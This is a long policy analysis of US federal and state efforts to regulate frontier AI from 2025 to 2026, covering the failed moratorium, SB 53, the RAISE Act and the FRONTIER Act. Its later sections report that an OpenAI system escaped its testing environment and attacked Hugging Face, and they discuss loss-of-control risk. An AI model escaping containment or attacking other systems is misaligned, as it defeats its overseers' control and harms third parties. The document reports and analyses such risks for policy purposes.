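Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt several kinds of law, including those on child online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exemption covered only generally applicable laws that affected AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A chatbot company accused of breaking a child-safety law could have argued in court that the law burdened it too much.

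Cantwell said the compromise would give Meta and TikTok a "get out of jail free card" (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*). In a statement the Senate Commerce Committee published, the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, argued that the compromise was in one way worse than the ten-year version, because the burden test also applied to common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for negligence.

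Late on Monday, June 30, Blackburn abandoned the deal and called its language "unacceptable", News From The States reported. She and Cantwell offered an amendment to delete the whole section. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed its collapse on China, Democratic politicians and left-wing groups, without mentioning the Republican governors who had opposed the ban.

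Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested deleting the section by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. He acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. After 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to delete the section, with Cruz in the majority. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole package, cast the only vote to keep it.

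Senators agreed on the merits far less than the margin suggests. Democrats had 47 votes, so the amendment needed only four Republicans. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had already signed a letter against the ban, and Susan Collins cosponsored the amendment. Once the outcome was clear, a Republican who supported the ban had little reason to cast a losing vote for it, especially since 17 Republican governors had opposed it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had fought the ban, said that hours before the vote the ban had looked as if it might survive.

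Republican leaders also wanted to finish the tax bill by July 4 and had almost no votes to spare. The Senate passed it 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House approved the final version 218–214. Greene was threatening to vote no over the ban, so keeping it would have put Trump's main domestic bill at risk.

### What the companies wanted, and their reasons

The idea was about a year old. Obsolete traces it to Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. By March 2025 several companies were asking the administration for federal preemption, in their comments on its AI Action Plan:

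- OpenAI wanted it alongside a "purely voluntary" federal framework.
- Google wanted a national framework for frontier models focused on national security.
- Meta wanted to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda".
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, wanted to override state restrictions on developing models.

Microsoft did not raise preemption in its comments. A trade group later lobbied for the ten-year ban on behalf of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, however, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AppleInsider. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the ban was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the largest companies wanted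 it but feared looking greedy. The lobbyist opposed the ban, so this account calls for some caution.

Supporters' main argument was that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies. A model sold nationally can face different definitions, deadlines and paperwork in each state, and a large state can in effect make policy for the others. Obsolete asked supporters for examples of state laws that contradict one another, so that obeying one means breaking another. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation, but gave no example of a contradiction. This weakens the claim that the laws conflict, but complying with different rules can still be expensive, especially for a small company without a legal department.

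The companies also argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. *Obsolete* responds that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has still been catching up. The comparison shows that strict rules and fast progress can coexist, but not that American state laws have no drawbacks.

Opponents objected most to the lack of a federal standard. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, complained on the Senate floor that the bill contained a ban instead of any plan to address the risks (Merkley, *AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025). Even Jay Obernolte, who supported the ban in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Congress had barred states from setting trucking prices in 1994 and from taxing internet access in 1998 without federal substitutes, so Obsolete overstates the case when it describes preemption without a replacement as something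 Congress has never really done. But those laws dealt with taxes and prices in industries that Congress understood fairly well, while the AI ban would have covered a technology that its own developers expected to change radically within the decade.

### Anthropic's opposition

Dario Amodei opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws in the New York Times on June 5, 2025. He thought AI might transform the world within two years, and wrote that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". Without a federal plan, he argued, it would mean "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

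Altman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. In a podcast interview described in Obsolete, he suggested that AI could advance too quickly for a detailed rulemaking process that takes several years, and he preferred an adaptive approach aimed at risky capabilities. His argument counts against rigid technical rules, but a ten-year freeze on state law is also rigid, so the argument does not justify one.

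Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of frontier models would have to publish how they test for national security and other catastrophic risks, how they reduce those risks, and what they did to make a model safe before release. Congress could use the information to decide whether stronger rules were needed. Once adopted, the federal standard could override state laws. Anthropic therefore opposed this ban but not preemption in principle, and its 2026 draft bill would also have displaced some state laws. The company belonged to TechNet, a trade association that had suggested a moratorium on state frontier AI laws until national standards existed.

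*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, accused Amodei of trying to hold back his competitors in *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so a requirement to publish one would have added little to its work. But OpenAI and Google had published similar policies, and writing one is a minor expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The accusation would be more convincing against a licensing system like the one Altman proposed in 2023.

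### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two states soon enacted laws close to Amodei's proposal. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 the year before, signed SB 53. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not let officials block a release.

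New York's legislature had gone further. In June 2025, while the Senate was debating the ban, it passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after state legislators agreed to change it. The revised law replaces that prohibition with disclosure rules that closely follow SB 53, though it requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

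The House ban would have stopped both states from enforcing these laws. The Cruz–Blackburn version would have done the same to either state if it took the money, because it covered laws that impose a "documentation" requirement on AI models. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass both laws and a similar one in Illinois. A developer can prepare much the same documents for both states because the two laws are similar, which weakens the patchwork argument as applied to frontier safety laws. The argument is stronger for laws on hiring software or chatbots, where states' approaches vary more.

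### The defense bill, an executive order and a framework

Guthrie had promised to keep working on preemption, and by November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to block state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding it to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and Trump publicly urged Congress to do so. The defense bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, but unlike the tax bill it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore Democratic support. Republicans also remained divided. In early December Scalise said the NDAA was not the right place for the measure, and Congress passed the defense bill without it.

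On December 11, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order relied on indirect pressure. He set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

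The order's threat to withhold broadband funding revived a condition that the Senate had deleted five months earlier. The condition is legally vulnerable because Congress controls federal spending and agencies can attach only the conditions that a law allows. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), lawyers who analyzed the order the month it was issued, expected legal hurdles and thought its full effect uncertain. The order did not stop state legislatures. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months later.

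The advisers released their proposal, a four-page framework with 27 recommendations, on March 20, 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress*, 2026). They asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), including laws that regulate AI development, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. They again allowed for child protection, but wanted existing agencies to handle oversight. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) said child safety might move faster than preemption, which divided the parties.

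Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that combined preemption with federal rules. Congress had not enacted preemption by early December.

### Why the ban failed

Federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, explains much of the Republican opposition. Governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their authority, and Greene said the ban would destroy federalism. It explains Blackburn's position less well, because she objected to the order in which Congress would act. She briefly accepted a five-year ban, and her July 1 statement said the states should not be blocked "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on child safety and privacy (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). In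 March 2026 she published her own draft AI bill, which the law firm Alston & Bird found generally in line with the White House priorities.

Child safety fits her conduct better, since the negotiations broke down over it. It was also hard for other members to dismiss. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to lawmakers that the ban would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity". But child safety may not have been the only obstacle, because none of the later proposals that protected child safety laws had passed by early December 2026. The comparison is imperfect, since those proposals also needed 60 votes in the Senate.

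Both explanations involve distrust of the companies. Blackburn said that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and Hawley had attacked the industry for years. Conservatives who might have accepted national rules for another industry did not want to give this one a decade without state regulation. Democrats shared the distrust, and many also opposed the tax bill for unrelated reasons.

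Senators were willing to protect state AI laws, but this is weak evidence that they wanted to write their own. They could delete a section without agreeing on what should replace it. To write a federal law, they would have had to choose a regulator, define the covered models and decide how much state law to displace. Blackburn acknowledged the Senate's difficulty on the floor when she said it had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology".

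In the final debate, lawmakers said little about the risks that Altman and Amodei had described to Congress. Blackburn spoke about children and performers, and Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Greene was an exception, warning of "skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. California and New York remained free to regulate catastrophic risk largely because senators were defending state laws on other subjects.

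## The FRONTIER Act: a bipartisan oversight bill and its revisions

A year after the Senate deleted the ban on state AI laws, Jay Obernolte, one of the ban's House supporters, tried to write the federal rules it had lacked. He worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Their proposal went through three versions between June and December 2026. The first would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, and the second would have overridden a narrower set of laws permanently. Trahan released the third without Obernolte, and it would not have overridden stronger state laws.

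### The June draft

On June 4, the pair published a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It was 269 pages long, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), largely because it covered much more than frontier models. It included sections on scholarships, job forecasts, liquid cooling and the use of AI to impersonate federal officials.

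The first part, on frontier developers, would have written CAISI into law and had it license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have needed an IVO to audit them twice a year. In return, they would have had three years without separate state rules on how they develop models. The federal audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

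Tech Times reported that labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, warned that the draft would stop states from passing even light-touch transparency rules. Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The industry worried that the plan did too much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes pushback against the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and the data that developers would have to share.

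The sponsors could meet the consumer groups' objection by overriding fewer state laws. The industry's objection was harder to meet, because the audits were a large part of what Congress was offering in place of state regulation.

### What changed in July

On July 23, seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on frontier developers as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Four colleagues joined them, making three sponsors from each party. One of the four, California Democrat Scott Peters, said he had supported the first draft so that the sponsors could develop a better bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

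| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte (R); Trahan (D) | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) |
| State laws overridden | Those on AI model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
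| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It tells the Attorney General within seven days | It tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Expiry of developers' duties | After three years | None |

States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not target developers. But the change did not exempt the frontier safety laws states had already passed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targeted.

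Public Knowledge moved from opposing the bill to supporting it, calling the July version "the best proposal (so far)". Rep. Lori Trahan's office circulated the quotation in a press release, *ICYMI*. The office had an obvious reason to publicize the change, but the bill's text supports the office's claim that the sponsors had narrowed preemption in response to criticism.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors stronger AI safeguards, objected that the bill would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines largely support this objection. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first license to hire one. Even if Commerce issued a license the day it finished the rules, these developers could wait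 about 18 months after the bill became law to hire an IVO. They would also have a year to publish a safety framework. The section on state laws has no such delay, so California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement in the meantime.

ARI also feared that courts would apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The wording is ambiguous in at least one place. The bill stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it is unclear whether this covers laws already in force, such as SB 53. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that took a favorable view of the bill, describes it as overriding new state laws, while Trahan's summary implies that it would override existing ones too. A court might have to decide which reading is right unless the sponsors deleted the word "new."

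The July bill's most surprising omission is the protection for whistleblowers. The June draft would have let employees who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department, and sue if the department took too long. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the July bill, calls this the draft's best-thought-out provision. It notes that an employee could still report an incident confidentially to Commerce but would have no protection from being fired. This is probably too pessimistic about California, where SB 53 protects whistleblowers. That subject is outside the three areas that the bill reserves for Congress, so the state protection should still apply. The sponsors may have dropped the section for procedural reasons. Trahan's office described the July bill as the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft, and giving the Labor Department a role could have brought in another committee,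 whose chair could also have held up the bill.

### Which developers the bill covers

The July bill covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The bill then sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including the figures for affiliated companies:

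- A **frontier developer** is any company that meets the computing threshold, whatever its finances.
- A **large frontier developer** has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion.
- A **very large frontier developer** has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Three hypothetical companies illustrate this. Each has trained a model above the threshold, and the amounts are totals for 36 months.

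| | Harrow | Pellam | Corvane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 million | $900 million | $6 billion |
| AI development spending | $1.4 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion |
| Tier | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
| Duties | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents | The same, plus a public safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use | The same as Pellam, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |
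| Maximum fine for one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Fine as a share of revenue | 100% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Harrow has spent enough to count as a large developer, but its revenue is too low, so it would not need a safety framework even if its model were the most capable of the three. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, defended the tiers as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary federal red tape. This makes sense for companies with few resources, but Harrow has spent $1.4 billion. The risk of catastrophe depends on what a model can do, and a well-funded laboratory may build a dangerous model before it has much to sell.

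The fines have the opposite problem because they don't adjust for a company's size. The bill sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost any of the three companies $30 million. That is three years of revenue for Harrow, but only roughly 18% of an average month's revenue for Corvane, which earns about $167 million a month. Corvane might decide that a fine costs less than delaying an important release, especially when competitors are close behind. The government could also ask a court to order Corvane to comply, which would probably worry the company more.

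The Commerce Department could raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would help if training became so cheap that ordinary companies crossed them. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### Frameworks, audits and IVOs

A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by committing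 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The June draft covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the July bill added cyber weapons.

The bill requires developers to follow their frameworks and provides two separate checks. Suppose Corvane promises to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons. In the yearly compliance audit, an outside auditor would find out whether Corvane ran the tests. An IVO would assess whether the tests were good enough to detect the danger. The IVO's work is more demanding, because a company with a weak framework could pass every compliance audit. Pellam would have only the compliance audit.

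Corvane would have to give its IVO access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to Commerce and Corvane at the same time, so Corvane could not ask for changes before officials saw it. Corvane would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether it considered the response adequate. Corvane would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

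The IVO judges whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not explain how to make that comparison. Suppose Corvane's model would probably speed up cancer research but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a deadly attack. Two competent IVOs could disagree about whether to accept that risk. Each would propose its own methods when it applied for a license, and Commerce would have to decide whether those methods were adequate.

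Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could encourage IVOs to develop better tests, but Corvane would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it, so IVOs could also compete by being lenient. To guard against this, the bill would require Commerce to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence, or whose approved models turned out to be too risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on the market every year. But the bill would also make IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

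ARI's other main objection, which is mostly right, was that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the IVO recommended that Corvane delay a release, Corvane would have to respond, but the bill itself does not require it to follow the recommendation. Commerce could write rules requiring some corrective action. Otherwise, the government's main way to stop the release would be an emergency order.

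Commerce might also struggle to do all this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a fair point, because the bill creates the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a line of its definitions section. It provides no staff or general budget for the office, although it allows Commerce to charge developers for the cost of registration. Richard Blumenthal's 2023 warning about an agency without enough money and scientists applies here too.

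### Emergency orders

If an IVO decided that a model's safeguards were so inadequate that they posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
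2. The Secretary issues a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.
3. The developer can request a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding and lasts up to 90 days.
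5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal.

Suppose Corvane receives a provisional order on March 1 and requests a hearing on March 11. The Secretary has until April 10 to decide, and the provisional order expires on April 15 at the latest. If the Secretary issues a final order on April 15, it runs until July 14. Corvane could therefore lose its model for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. If it ignored the orders, it would risk fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke them could go to prison for up to ten years.

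Besides banning sales, the Secretary could use these orders to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. This matters if the danger comes from a system the developer has not released, as it did in the OpenAI incident that month. An order would normally also cover new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of harm. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model presents such a risk today even if nobody expects an attack soon. The sponsors probably meant something narrower, but a developer would have reason to ask for a tighter definition.

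Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary instead let the provisional order expire after 45 days, the developer might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. The Secretary could issue a second order only if the facts were materially different, but a developer could still lose six weeks of sales of its best product without being able to bring an ordinary court challenge.

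### Why a developer might want the emergency power

In return, one clause protects developers by making these emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on another law unless that law expressly referred to the section. A restriction imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

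Under the July bill, an order would have to identify the danger, state the conditions for lifting the restriction and describe any fix that would work. The Secretary would have to lift the restriction once the company met those conditions. Anthropic's loss of two models in June 2026, with no published test that it could have passed, shows why these requirements could be valuable. Congress would also receive a copy of the order within three days, which would make it harder for a president to punish one company quietly while sparing a competitor. The bill's power is close to the temporary statutory one that Adam Conner had recommended.

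But the clause might not have protected Anthropic. It covers only actions based in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid the procedure by saying it was keeping a model from foreigners or was worried about damage below $1 billion. The developer would then have to persuade a court that this was not the real reason. Even if the procedure had applied, a provisional order could have lasted the whole time that Anthropic's models were unavailable, so the company would probably not have been heard in court any sooner.

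Informal pressure would be even harder to prevent. A request like the one that delayed the broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 might fall within the clause, which covers any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. But making a request unenforceable changes little if the company has already agreed to it. The clause would mainly help a developer that wanted to refuse.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

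In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, cited the escape when the sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, and said it had happened that week. The bill's text is time-stamped the morning of July 22, so the sponsors had probably drafted the emergency power before they knew what had happened.

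The incident made the idea of such a power much more likely to get attention. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that day on a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the situation a "four-alarm fire". He supported the bill as one that could pass, but described it as "not perfect" and only a first step.

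Houchin said the escape was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would have achieved only part of what she wanted. It would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control to Commerce within 72 hours, and state attorneys general could have asked to receive such reports. But the reports would have been confidential, and the public would have learned about them from yearly summaries, starting in 2028, that combine incidents and omit company names.

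The bill probably would not have prevented the escape, either. A framework must explain how a developer protects model weights from theft or unauthorized changes, but it isn't specifically required to cover containment, meaning how to keep a model inside its test environment. Commerce could add containment to its minimum requirements, and a good IVO might notice if it was weak. The escape alone would not have been enough for an emergency order, because the Secretary would have had to find a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

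### What the companies said

The frontier developers appear to have said little in public about the bill. Trahan's office listed unnamed "industry stakeholders" among its supporters, while the industry objections in the Washington Examiner were to the June draft. The July bill partly addressed the complaint about audits by raising the revenue threshold for hiring an IVO and adding a spending test, but the largest companies would still have had to hire one.

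A single federal standard and the exclusive-means clause would have helped developers, but they would also have had to give outsiders access to their systems and accept that Commerce could stop them from training a model. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. This suggests that the company wanted something different from the July bill, though it might still have been willing to accept a stricter bill than its own.

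### Trahan's revision

By early December Trahan had revised the bill, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version does not preempt stronger state laws. It would still rely on IVOs, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The article calls it less prescriptive than the two other serious frontier AI bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

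Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, and neither had publicly explained his absence by December 4. The most likely reason is preemption. He had supported the ten-year ban in 2025, and his office had promoted the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". He may have thought that a federal law without preemption would lose its main benefit, because developers would have to follow the federal rules as well as any stricter state ones.

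Timing is another possible explanation. The July bill was weeks from expiring, and Democrats were about to take control of Congress. Trahan may have been writing for the next Congress, where she would need fewer Republican votes in the House, and Obernolte could wait to see what she offered him. He was still interested in legislation as of September, when he and Trahan signed a letter asking House leaders to act.

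His absence still mattered because the FRONTIER Act now had no Republican sponsors, down from three in July. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer. Trahan had probably made the FRONTIER Act easier for Democrats to support but harder to enact, because even in a Democratic Congress it would probably need votes from some Republican senators and Trump's signature.

### Why the July bill stalled

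The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, showed no further action by September. The Science Committee had approved Obernolte's narrower bill on CAISI in June, so its members were willing to consider AI legislation. But the FRONTIER Act was introduced late in July of an election year, which left the two committees little time to deal with a new regulator and a contested limit on state law.

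On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter asking House leaders from both parties to respond urgently to the recent incidents. Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick were the only Republicans among the ten signers. The group urged Congress to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved and to others ready for committees to consider. The FRONTIER Act was in the second group, so leaders could not schedule a vote on it as easily as on a bill that had been through committee.

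The same day, the House passed the bill on data center power costs, and members then went home to campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson had said the companies could "self-regulate." He was speaking about the industry in general, but his view was hard to reconcile with a bill that would license outside inspectors and let the Commerce Department suspend a model.

The White House had its own reasons to dislike the bill, and Republican leaders could see them without an explicit veto threat. Obernolte and Trahan proposed to override fewer state laws than Trump's advisers had requested in March, and to create a new office, whereas the advisers preferred existing agencies. The exclusive-means clause would also have limited Trump, who boasted of his power over AI companies and had already used it.

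By December the administration was seeking outside audits without the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A developer that met the deadline would take on a burden similar to one in the FRONTIER Act but gain no protection against the next unexpected order from the president.

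## AI companies ask to be slowed, June to November 2026

While the FRONTIER Act went through its three versions, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for stricter rules than either company had sought from Congress in 2025. By the end of November both wanted limits on how fast or how far AI could advance. They worried more about the models they expected to build in the next year or two than about those they had already released.

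### Legislating for models that do not exist yet

Dario Amodei's main complaint in June was that political institutions move too slowly to keep up with AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Four years earlier, Amodei wrote, models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now they did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If the trend lasted another year or two, he expected the "country of geniuses" that Jack Clark had described to the House in 2025. Congress can take several years to act, so a law written for today's models may take effect after developers have replaced them several times.

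Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers could have waited about 18 months after passage to hire an outside verifier. Even if Congress had passed the bill within a year, they could have waited until early 2029. On Amodei's forecast, powerful AI would probably have arrived by mid-2028.

OpenAI had a similar timetable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the company had predicted it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. He was much less certain and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. An ordinary bill would come too late if it takes several months, but Congress would have time for the usual hearings and amendments if it takes several years.

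Amodei acknowledged the risk that members who legislate for a forecast may write rules for a danger that never appears and miss the one that does. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Congress could reduce this risk by tying duties to capabilities, so that a rule takes effect only when a model can do something specified in advance. Both companies had proposed such rules by the autumn.

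### Why Anthropic moved beyond disclosure

Amodei used the same dilemma to explain why Anthropic had supported disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. It intended disclosure to supply the evidence for more precise rules later. He thought the time for those rules had come in spring 2026, when Mythos showed that a model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and risks from autonomous AI perhaps soon after.

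Amodei now wanted Congress to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test any model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. He also asked for security standards and prompt incident reports, and said even stricter rules might become necessary if models came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

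Amodei's account of Anthropic moving from disclosure to binding rules omits that in July 2023 he asked senators to make new models pass safety tests before release. Anthropic first asked for binding tests, settled for disclosure when few legislators wanted more, and then returned to its original request with better evidence. Amodei partly acknowledges this when he writes that the milder measures "felt like all that was possible".

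The essay appeared on June 10, eight days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory. He had also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in any power to block a model. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models.

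### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees of other developers joined the call on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

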